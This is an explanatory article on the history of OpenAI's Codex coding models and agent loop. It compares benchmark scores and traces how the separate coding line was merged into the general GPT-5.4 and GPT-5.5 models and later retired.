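# The end of OpenAI's separate Codex models, and GPT-5.5's gains in coding and computer use

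## What is Codex, and which models have carried the name?

OpenAI uses the name Codex for both a programming agent and a series of AI models trained to write code. The agent is a program that lets a model act on a computer over many steps. It opens a project's files, changes them, runs them and tests the result, querying a model at each step for the next action. OpenAI released the first Codex model in 2021 and withdrew it in 2023. It revived the name in the spring of 2025 for the agent and a new model to run inside it. The last numbered model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026. A general model then replaced it in the agent, which OpenAI continues to develop. In April 2026, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, confirmed that the company no longer had a separate line of coding models, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex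 again, folding it into GPT-5.5*.

The Codex agent comes in several forms. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the name Codex for a command-line program (Codex CLI), a cloud service and an extension for the code editor VS Code, all running on the same core. *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's blog post, calls Codex a brand name for OpenAI's coding models and tools together. That describes the marketing fairly, but the agent and the models can change independently. The command-line agent was already running OpenAI's general models o3 and o4-mini a month before the first of the new Codex models existed.

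### One bug fix, step by step

When OpenAI launched the cloud agent, it showed the agent's work on a real bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. One astropy function takes a mathematical model built from smaller models and works out which inputs affect which outputs. For two independent straight-line models, it correctly returns a two-by-two table with True on the diagonal and False elsewhere. If a user nests that pair inside a larger model, the function marks all four of the pair's cells True, as though each line depended on the other's input. The request in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) contains the bug report and an instruction to fix the bug by editing and testing the code in the repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history.

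A language model cannot do this alone. It takes in text (and, in newer versions, images) and produces text, but it cannot open a file without the program around it, called the harness. According to Bolin, the harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools (including a shell, which runs typed commands), the rules on which folders the agent may write to, any guidance from the project's owners, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Software then converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Tokens are also the unit of billing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists the model's price as $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written.

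The model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it works out what to do. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much it reasons; for GPT-5.3-Codex the levels are low, medium, high and xhigh. The model then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. In the astropy case, a sensible first call would print the file that contains the faulty function. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. With the source code now in the prompt, the model can request an edit and then a run of the project's tests. If a test still fails, the harness appends the error message, and the model can use it to write its next edit. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, which returns control to the user.

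Bolin calls everything between a user's message and that closing reply one turn, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The harness resends the whole conversation with each query, so the total number of tokens the model processes grows quickly. If the first prompt holds 10,000 tokens and each of fifty steps adds 2,000, the conversation ends at 110,000 tokens, but the model processes about 2.95 million over the run. Most of that is repetition, and OpenAI's servers can reuse the earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. The harness therefore adds new material at the end and avoids changing what came before. An early version listed its tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the reuse.

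Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query, including both what it reads and what it writes. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the maximum is 400,000. Near the limit, the Codex agent replaces the conversation so far with a much shorter version and continues from there, a process called compaction.

Benchmarks run this loop on a fixed set of tasks and count the successes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real Python projects, and automated tests check whether each repair works. Each score measures a model, a harness and an effort setting together, so changing any of them can change the result.

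### The first Codex model, 2021 to 2023

The 2021 Codex model could write a short function from a description of what the function should do, but it had no loop. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made it by further training its GPT language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories on the hosting site GitHub.

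To measure this, they wrote a set of 164 problems by hand, called HumanEval. Writing them by hand mattered because the model had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing puzzles. Each problem had an average of 7.7 tests, and a solution counted only if it passed all of them. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-3, OpenAI's general model at the time, solved none, and GPT-J, an open model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%.

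Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when it had a hundred attempts at each and a single passing program counted as success. To estimate such figures, the researchers generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k programs picked at random works. Chen and colleagues offered repeated sampling as an approximation to the way programmers try something, see it break and fix it. The approximation is loose, because the 2021 model wrote its hundredth program with no more information than its first, whereas a second attempt in the agent loop can use the error message from the first.

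OpenAI's researchers expected that starting from GPT-3, which was already trained on ordinary language, would produce a better coding model than starting from scratch. Training converged faster, but the resulting model was no better. They suspected that the code dataset was so large that the head start stopped mattering. This bears on the later question of whether coding needs its own model. On that evidence, Codex's coding ability came almost entirely from the code it was trained on, and a general model without that data could hardly program.

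One version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that completes code as a programmer types. OpenAI offered others to outside developers in a free trial that lasted less than two years. It announced their retirement on 20 March 2023 and shut them down three days later, according to its record of withdrawn models, *Deprecations*. Developers objected to the short notice, and researchers objected to losing the means of reproducing their results, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising researchers continued access. OpenAI recommended that everyone else move to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the general model then behind ChatGPT, which The Decoder thought was probably better at programming anyway.

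### codex-1 and the return of a special model

For the next two years OpenAI had no model by that name. It brought the name back with Codex CLI on 16 April 2025 and a cloud agent on 16 May. Visual Studio Magazine's *The return of Codex AI as an agent* (2025) quotes the notices of both releases that OpenAI added to its 2021 announcement. The cloud agent ran on codex-1, a version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of that spring.

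Researchers had specialised the 2021 model by training it on more code. For codex-1, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks were real coding jobs in a variety of computing environments. OpenAI (2025), in a safety document that accompanied the launch, says the training was meant to teach the model to write code in the style human reviewers prefer, follow instructions closely, and run tests repeatedly until they pass.

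OpenAI said codex-1 improved on o3 mainly by producing cleaner changes that a human could review and merge without much rework. The astropy fix was one of the company's side-by-side examples. OpenAI tested codex-1 with a context of up to 192,000 tokens at medium effort, and a typical task took between one and thirty minutes. The agent could not yet accept images, and users could not correct it during a task. OpenAI also trained a smaller, faster model from o4-mini for the command line, where people wait for each answer.

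GPT-5-Codex followed on 15 September 2025, a month after GPT-5. Willison first called it a fine-tune, meaning a finished model given extra training, but withdrew the word because OpenAI had only said "version of GPT-5". Unlike the 2021 paper, the launch posts for the later models don't give the model's size, data or learning schedule. They describe the training by the types of task it included, which for GPT-5-Codex were building projects from scratch, adding features and tests, debugging, large refactors and code review. OpenAI used the same training method as for codex-1, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025).

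GPT-5-Codex varied its thinking time more than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) ranks requests from the company's own staff by how many tokens the model generated. In the lightest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the heaviest tenth, it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. During trials, it sometimes worked alone for more than seven hours on one large task. Because the ranking is by tokens rather than difficulty, the figures show a wider spread but don't prove that the extra thought always went to the requests that needed it.

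The model also specialised in code review, which means checking a proposed change for faults before it enters the project. OpenAI trained it to explore and run the surrounding code as well as read the change. The company had experienced engineers judge the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and they found fewer of them wrong or trivial, though the text of the post doesn't include a sample size.

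GPT-5-Codex also scored higher than GPT-5 at refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% and GPT-5 scored 33.9%, both at high effort. The tasks came from large, established repositories in several languages, and one required changes to 232 files to pass a single variable through an entire application. Willison objected that nobody outside OpenAI could examine the test, and he took the result mainly as a sign of what the company had focused on. That seems right, because although the 17-point difference is large, OpenAI trained the model and also designed and ran the test.

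Because of its training, GPT-5-Codex also needed fewer instructions. OpenAI told users they no longer had to spell out rules on style and cleanliness, and Willison noticed that the agent's built-in instructions for GPT-5-Codex were notably shorter than those for other models. OpenAI recommended GPT-5-Codex only for agentic coding, in which the model plans, edits and tests over many steps without a person directing each one, leaving GPT-5 for everything else.

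### Longer runs: the 5.1 and 5.2 models

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its new general model, along with a coding version, GPT-5.1-Codex. Within a week or so, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1-Codex as the agent's default with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Earlier harnesses had already shortened conversations that grew too long, a process called compaction, but *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the new model as OpenAI's first trained to work that way, across several context windows and through millions of tokens on one task. OpenAI reported internal runs of more than 24 hours. The model was also OpenAI's first to include training for Windows, and it introduced the xhigh effort setting.

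Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of multi-step command-line tasks, it scored 58.1%, compared with 52.8%. These results somewhat overstate Codex-Max's advantage, because it ran at xhigh effort and its predecessor at high. In a fairer comparison on SWE-bench Verified, with both models at medium effort, Codex-Max did better with 30% fewer thinking tokens.

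According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), Codex-Max was built on an update to OpenAI's basic reasoning model, which had itself been trained on agentic tasks in software, mathematics, research, medicine and computer use. The ability to act over many steps with tools had set the Codex models apart, but by late 2025 OpenAI was training its basic model to do this before any specialization for coding.

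OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2, on 18 December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), additional training made the model better at working after compaction, more reliable at large refactors and migrations (moving a project from one technology to another), better on Windows, and stronger at cybersecurity. The model could also interpret screenshots and diagrams more accurately.

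How much did the special training still add? OpenAI published the relevant scores two months later, alongside those of the next model, with almost every test run at xhigh effort:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code in four languages) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
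| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 74.6% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (cybersecurity) | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop by sight) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| GDPval (office and professional tasks, wins or ties) | 70.9% (high effort) | no score | 70.9% |

GPT-5.2-Codex scored less than two points above its general counterpart on each of the three programming tests, and marginally below it on the cybersecurity challenges. In 2021, by contrast, the special training had raised the score from 0% to 28.8%. The tests may well not measure some of what OpenAI was training for, such as code that is easy to review or steady performance over a day-long run. Still, a developer choosing between the two models on these scores alone would have had little reason to prefer GPT-5.2-Codex.

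### GPT-5.3-Codex and Spark

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first in the series that OpenAI introduced as more than a coding model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), it brings the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex and the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2 "together in one model". The company described the model as a large step toward a single general-purpose agent, and code as a tool for operating a computer and finishing whole jobs.

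The scores partly support this. GPT-5.3-Codex's largest gain over GPT-5.2-Codex, more than 26 points, was in operating a desktop, which doesn't necessarily involve programming. The gain brought it close to the roughly 72% that people score on the same test. Its score for repairing real code, the traditional job of a Codex model, rose by less than half a point. It scored the same as GPT-5.2 on GDPval, which covers well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, such as making presentations and spreadsheets.

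But GDPval is the only test of general professional work in the set, and on it GPT-5.3-Codex ran at a higher effort setting than the model it matched. OpenAI gave no scores for mathematics, science or ordinary conversation, where a general model also has to do well, and it did not explain how it had combined the two kinds of training. Its documentation still described the model as optimised for agentic coding in Codex or similar environments. So by February the coding models had gained much of the general models' ability, but OpenAI had not yet shown that a single model could serve everybody. It tried to do that with GPT-5.4 a month later.

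GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to find security flaws in software, and the first it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. As a precaution, the Codex agent could reroute risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2. OpenAI also called it the first of its models to be "instrumental in creating itself", but the phrase suggests more than the company's examples show, since people chose the tasks and acted on the results. Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, and engineers used the agent to track down faults in the harness. One researcher had the model write simple text-matching rules to estimate how often it asked users for clarification, and the resulting report showed more progress per turn and fewer questions.

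A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version built for speed. It ran on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, and produced more than 1,000 tokens a second, fast enough for a programmer to interrupt and redirect it while it worked. But its context window was limited to 128,000 tokens, and it accepted only text. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) explains that Spark makes small, targeted edits by default and runs tests only if the user asks. OpenAI had trained codex-1 to run tests repeatedly until they passed, but a person watching Spark work can check each edit themselves.

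Most of these models are now out of service. OpenAI shut off GPT-5-Codex and the 5.1 and 5.2 Codex models for outside developers on 23 July 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex still runs, but OpenAI announced on 1 October that it will shut the model down on 1 April 2027. The company recommends GPT-6 Sol, a general model, as the replacement.

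## What did OpenAI end, and when?

OpenAI ended its separate series of coding models on 5 March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4, a general model meant to also do the work of GPT-5.3-Codex. It kept the Codex agent and continued to offer several older Codex models for months. The clearest statement that no more separate coding models would follow came only in late April, in an X post by Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience.

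### Huet's statement

Huet was responding to a question about whether OpenAI would make a GPT-5.5-Codex. Programmers had reason to expect one, because OpenAI had released Codex versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, each within six weeks of the general model. Willison (2026) posted Huet's answer on 25 April, two days after GPT-5.5 came out, but only paraphrased the question. Huet wrote that OpenAI had "unified Codex and the main model into a single system" as of GPT-5.4, "so there's no separate coding line anymore." He added that GPT-5.5 went further in the same direction and was much better at agentic coding and at operating a computer.

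Huet used "Codex" to mean the models, since OpenAI was still developing the agent of the same name. His phrase "a single system" doesn't make clear how OpenAI combined the Codex and general models. OpenAI could have trained one model on both kinds of task from the start, or added the Codex training to a general model at the end.

Huet wrote that the merger happened with GPT-5.4. In its article on his post, The Decoder wrote in the headline that OpenAI had folded Codex into GPT-5.5, but named GPT-5.4 in the first sentence. Readers who rely on the headline will date the change seven weeks too late.

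The merger was already public in March. heise online's news report *GPT-5.4* described the model as an attempt to bring together previously separate lines. OpenAI called GPT-5.4 its "first mainline reasoning model" to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. "Mainline" means the general-purpose series, whose previous reasoning model was GPT-5.2. OpenAI skipped the number 5.3 partly to mark the size of the step and partly "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex". If it had named the model GPT-5.3, developers would have seen it beside GPT-5.3-Codex and could not have told from the names which was newer or better at programming.

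The March announcement did not rule out future Codex models, so Huet's post added new information. Even after the merger, the general series still included more than one model. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it expected its Instant models, which answer quickly in ChatGPT, to develop at a different speed from its reasoning models.

OpenAI's *Changelog* records what the company adds to its API, the interface through which other people's programs use its models. Together with the launch announcements, it gives this sequence for 2026:

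| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 24 February | GPT-5.3-Codex reaches the API |
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, the Codex agent and the API |
| 22 April | OpenAI announces the retirement of five older Codex models |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and the Codex agent |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5 reaches the API |
| 25 April | Willison posts Huet's confirmation |

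The retirements of 22 April covered every Codex model still in the API from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI later listed the general models GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra as substitutes. When it announced the end of codex-mini-latest, a small model for the command-line agent, in November 2025, it had instead directed developers to another Codex model, GPT-5-Codex-Mini.

The April notice also covered OpenAI's separate models for computer use and for deep research (long investigations on the web). Their replacements are general GPT-5.6 models too.

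### What continued

The Codex agent survived, and its use spread beyond programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that more than 85% of the company's staff used the agent every week, including people in finance, communications and marketing. In July OpenAI put Codex, ordinary chat and an office-work product called ChatGPT Work into one desktop app. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, reassured programmers that the existing Codex app was staying, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). In September OpenAI began a public test of a service that lets other companies build agents on a Codex harness run by OpenAI.

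Some of the models also stayed in use. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Models*, the agent's guide to choosing a model, still listed GPT-5.3-Codex as a recommended model, with a note that its coding capabilities "now also power GPT-5.4". OpenAI marked only that model as available for cloud tasks, and users could not change the default model for those tasks. So programmers who used the cloud agent were apparently still using a Codex model for a time after Huet's post.

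Spark, the small, very fast version of GPT-5.3-Codex, remained available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers as a research preview. None of the general models in the guide matched its top rating for speed, so they had not replaced it for programmers who wanted to watch and correct each edit.

OpenAI also kept making specialised models for cybersecurity. When GPT-5.5 came out, organisations that defend critical infrastructure could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber under strict security requirements. OpenAI described that model as "cyber-permissive". GPT-5.6 Cyber followed in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Cyber as purpose-trained, and approved users can have it reproduce a software flaw and check that an attack exploiting the flaw works.

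Much of that work involves reading, running and repairing code, so OpenAI still trains models specially for some tasks that involve code, even though it ended its separate coding models. It sold the Codex models widely, but it approves each customer for the purpose-trained cyber models. It also limits access to its Rosalind models for biological research to approved organisations.

### Choosing a model after the merger

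Before March, a developer choosing a model had to decide whether a job counted as coding. A company whose product repaired software and wrote reports about the repairs might have used two models and tested both, but it could now use either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for both tasks.

The remaining choices were about size, speed and effort. In May OpenAI advised users of the Codex agent to start with GPT-5.5 for most tasks. It suggested Spark for near-instant edits, and GPT-5.4 mini for lighter coding and for subagents, which are helpers that take on part of a larger job. The app, the command-line program and the editor extension automatically used a recommended model for developers who had never set one.

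GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in the Codex agent, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex, but a million tokens in the API. It cost more than twice as much per token as GPT-5.3-Codex, which mattered to people who had chosen the older model for its price.

Developers who moved to a general model also got a longer notice period. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but only three for what it calls specialised variants, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. The five models in the April notice got almost exactly three months, as OpenAI shut them down on 23 July. The extra three months can matter more than a point or two on a benchmark to a company that has to test a new model before putting it into a product.

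GitHub, which sells OpenAI's models through its Copilot programming tool, kept the two lines separate for longer. On 5 June, six weeks after Huet's post, it withdrew both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex from most of Copilot. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) suggests replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### OpenAI's models since GPT-5.5

OpenAI has not added another Codex model to its API since GPT-5.3-Codex on 24 February. Its main general releases after GPT-5.5, with the uses it gives for them, are these:

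| Date in 2026 | Model | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | The most demanding work |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | A balance of ability and cost |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | Efficient, high-volume work |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The hardest jobs, from request to finished result |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reasoning over text and images, at two price levels |
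| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Complex coding and professional work, at a lower cost than GPT-6 Astra |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Visual reasoning, computer use and writing |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | The hardest projects |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work |

The second part of each name mostly indicates how capable and expensive the model is. OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Sol lists coding first, alongside professional work in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a single model, available through ChatGPT Work, the Codex agent and the API, and lists software engineering among its strengths. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the November models in the same way and offers them in the same three places. Willison's *GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) gives their API names as gpt-6.2-astra and gpt-6.2-sol, and mentions no Codex version.

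OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as a new standard for professional work. GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) describes both models as "designed for agentic coding and code review", which might suggest that the coding line had returned under another name. But GitHub was writing for Copilot customers, who use the models to program.

As of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's lists show that it has not sold another model under the Codex name, but they don't show how it trains its general models. OpenAI may well give those models as much special training in coding as it once gave the Codex models, or more. That would be consistent with Huet's statement, since he ruled out a separate line but didn't say that the specialised training had stopped.

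### The retirement of GPT-5.3-Codex and Spark

OpenAI superseded GPT-5.3-Codex after four weeks, but the model has stayed in use long afterwards. On 17 May it became the base model for Copilot's business customers, which is the model an organisation gets until it approves others. GitHub had announced the plan on 18 March, after GPT-5.4 came out.

GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) explains the appeal of an older model to large companies. They review a model's security and safety before their staff may use it, so a model that is withdrawn after a few months is hardly worth reviewing. GitHub and OpenAI therefore guaranteed these customers access to GPT-5.3-Codex for a full year, until 4 February 2027. GitHub also reported that its enterprise customers kept an unusually large share of the code the model wrote, but it gave no figure and no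 comparison with GPT-5.4.

People who used the Codex agent through a ChatGPT subscription lost the model much sooner. On OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that it had gone suddenly on 2 June while OpenAI's page of available models still listed it. The user accepted that OpenAI had announced plans to retire its cheaper models but denied that it had given this date, and called the removal a breach of contract. OpenAI's three-month promise did not cover subscription users because it applies to the API.

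The agent still used GPT-5.3-Codex for code review in September, according to OpenAI's list of usage rates from that month. By then, GPT-5.4 had been out for six months and GPT-6 Astra had also been released. The list gives no reason for the choice, but GPT-5.3-Codex was evidently still good enough, or cheap enough, for one of the jobs the Codex models had specialised in.

The model will be available in the API until 1 April 2027, eight weeks after the Copilot guarantee runs out. OpenAI gave six months' notice, twice what its policy requires for a Codex model.

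Spark's status is less certain. LLM Reference's *GPT-5.3 Codex Spark*, an entry in an independent catalogue of models, marks it as deprecated and lists GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI's recommended replacement. OpenAI's retirement pages don't list Spark, but that is weak evidence about its status, because those pages cover the API and OpenAI offered Spark as a preview to ChatGPT subscribers.

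## Why replace a coding model with a general one?

By March 2026 OpenAI had a general model, GPT-5.4, that programmed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex and was much better at office work. Most customers had little reason to choose the coding model, although GPT-5.4 cost more to run and scored slightly lower on command-line tasks. OpenAI has said little about its reasons for the merger and nothing about how it trained the combined model.

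### How OpenAI makes a coding model

A coding model and a general one can share most of their training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the stages to Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text and code. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet good at carrying out tasks. It then practices solving problems through reinforcement learning, and a last round of training shapes how it behaves with users.

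Codex-1 was "the same model as o3 with additional reinforcement fine-tuning", according to Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train it. He was speaking in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast episode from soon after the launch. Wang said OpenAI's reasoning models could already beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests, but often wrote code that professional engineers would not have accepted. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, compared the extra training to a gifted graduate's first three years in a job.

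Each practice task needs a working copy of a project, the software to run it, and a way to grade the result. Real projects often lack a way to grade results. When Wang looked through the code of Embiricos's former startup as possible training material, he found no unit tests. Without tests, it is hard to check automatically whether a repair works. The team therefore had to build realistic training environments. It ran customers' tasks on the same container system, so the model would work under the conditions it had practised in.

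Programming suits this method because a computer can check much of the work. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had become very good at training models on whatever it could measure, starting with mathematics and programming. A slide deck has no equivalent of a test suite, so OpenAI has another AI model grade such work against written criteria. A merged model depends on that kind of grading because it has to be trained on office work as well as code.

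### Do coding and other skills help each other?

A merged model stores all its skills in the same parameters, so a change that improves one skill also affects the others. This is true whether the developer mixes coding and office tasks in one training run or trains two specialists and then teaches a third model to imitate both.

Let c be the direction of parameter change that improves coding fastest, and w the same for office work. A small step of size η along c changes performance at office work by roughly η(c · w), where the dot product c · w measures how far the two directions agree. If it is positive, coding practice also improves office work, which researchers call transfer, and if it is negative, coding practice makes office work worse, which they call interference. A developer can't know the sign in advance, and it may change during training.

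Some skills should transfer between coding and other computer work. An agent has to plan, choose tools, notice when a step has failed and keep track of a long job whether it is fixing a bug or reconciling two spreadsheets. Brockman said OpenAI had come to see its technology as "mostly not about code at all. It's mostly about solving problems." Agents can also use code to do other work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 can operate a browser either by clicking on what a screenshot shows or by writing a program that controls the browser.

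OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.3-Codex are consistent with transfer from coding to other work. On BrowseComp, which tests persistent web research, the coding model scored 77.3% and the general GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%. On an internal test of building spreadsheet models like those junior investment bankers make, they scored 79.3% and 68.4%, respectively. But GPT-5.3-Codex was released about two months after GPT-5.2, and OpenAI was already promoting it for slide decks and data analysis, so OpenAI may have trained it directly on such work. It also scored lower than GPT-5.2 on one professional test, FinanceAgent, with 54.0% against 59.5%.

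Researchers can run more controlled experiments on open models. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and measured how training in one field affected the others. Mathematics, code and science improved readily with training in other fields, while logic, simulation and tables needed training in their own field to improve much. They attribute the difference to base models seeing far more mathematics, code and science during pre-training. If the same holds for OpenAI's models, which also combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, coding ability should hold up fairly well when a coding model is merged into a general one, but a coding model won't become good with spreadsheets without training on them.

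### OpenAI's reasons and outsiders' guesses

OpenAI gave two reasons in March: the change made it simpler to choose a model in the Codex agent, and general skills help with long programming jobs, where a model has to "use tools, iterate, and push work further with less manual intervention."

OpenAI demonstrated the idea with a theme-park game that GPT-5.4 built from a single request and that runs in a browser. The model generated the artwork, wrote the code and tested the game by playing it, laying paths and placing rides over several rounds and checking that the visitors reacted. A model that could only write code would have needed a person to play the game. However, OpenAI chose the example, and the request specified what to test.

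Embiricos had described a similar plan in 2025. OpenAI would pick an audience, build tests and a better model for it, and later add the results to something everyone could use. He gave Codex and GPT-4.1, an earlier model aimed at developers, as examples of the first step. He said people should not have to decide whether a job called for the coding agent or the shopping agent. He was talking mostly about products, and one product can run several models, but his account suggests that OpenAI never meant specialisation to be permanent.

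Saving computing power is a plausible further reason. A separate coding model needs its own training, safety tests and share of the servers, and OpenAI would have to repeat the special training whenever it improved the general model. When Brockman explained to Kantrowitz why OpenAI had given up its Sora video models, which are built very differently from GPT, he said that two diverging kinds of model are hard to sustain when computing power is short. He contrasted Sora with speech and image generation, which use the same core technology as GPT with small changes. The Codex models were closer still to the general ones, so OpenAI saved much less by ending them than by ending Sora's video work.

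Outsiders also pointed to competition. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* presents the model as an attempt to win business customers back from Anthropic, whose Claude models do both coding and office work. That may explain why OpenAI wanted a strong general model, but not why it stopped making a coding version. Willison (2026) suggested a simpler reason in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, written on the day of that model's release. He wrote that GPT-5.4 beat the specialist coding model on all the relevant benchmarks, and wondered whether the Codex line had merged into the main one. He was right about the merger, but GPT-5.4 did not beat the coding model on one of the relevant benchmarks.

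### GPT-5.3-Codex against GPT-5.4

OpenAI published scores for both models on the following tests, nearly all at xhigh effort:

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional tasks, wins or ties) | 70.9% | 83.0% | +12.1 |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets (internal) | 79.3% | 87.3% | +8.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 77.3% | 82.7% | +5.4 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 65.1% | 68.1% | +3.0 |
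| Toolathlon (jobs across several applications) | 51.9% | 54.6% | +2.7 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 54.0% | 56.0% | +2.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop) | 74.0% | 75.0% | +1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real code) | 56.8% | 57.7% | +0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 92.6% | 92.8% | +0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 77.3% | 75.1% | −2.2 |

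The GDPval gain is much too large to dismiss as chance, and the spreadsheet result supports it. These results are the best argument for GPT-5.4 for a company that wants reports and financial models as well as code. But OpenAI put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents when it developed the model, so the most likely cause is direct training on office work. Combining that training with coding in one model may have contributed nothing to the gain. OpenAI also designed both tests, and it gave GPT-5.3-Codex custom skills (packages of instructions for particular kinds of work) on GDPval without saying whether GPT-5.4 got them too.

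BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a gain of 5.4 points means nearly 70 more correct answers. But the test runs on the live web, so conditions can differ between runs. OpenAI warned that it tested GPT-5.4 later than GPT-5.2 and with a longer list of blocked sites, and that the scores also reflect changes to its search system. It did not say when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the gain could therefore come from better search results.

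The other differences are small. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so GPT-5.4 completed about three more than GPT-5.3-Codex. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, it completed six or seven more. The desktop scores differ by only one point because OpenAI had re-measured GPT-5.3-Codex, which originally scored 64.7%, with sharper screenshots. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computing power, scored one point below the standard GPT-5.4 on GDPval, which suggests that a one-point difference can mean little.

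The same caution applies to the fall on Terminal-Bench. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so 2.2 points is about two of them. The drop could be slight interference, a side effect of spending less of the training on command-line work, or luck. It does mean that GPT-5.4 did not win on every test, contrary to Willison's claim. Across the two programming tests, GPT-5.4 was about level with the model it replaced, which gives no support to the hope that broader training would make the model better at coding.

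GPT-5.4, the combined model, did not lead on every test of professional work. On FinanceAgent, it scored higher than GPT-5.3-Codex but 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.2, the previous general model.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also partly a general model, because OpenAI had already given it GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. The table therefore compares two partly general models. A fair test of specialisation would compare a coding version and a general version of the same base model, each given the same amount of training. The closest public comparison is between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were less than two points apart on every programming test OpenAI reported.

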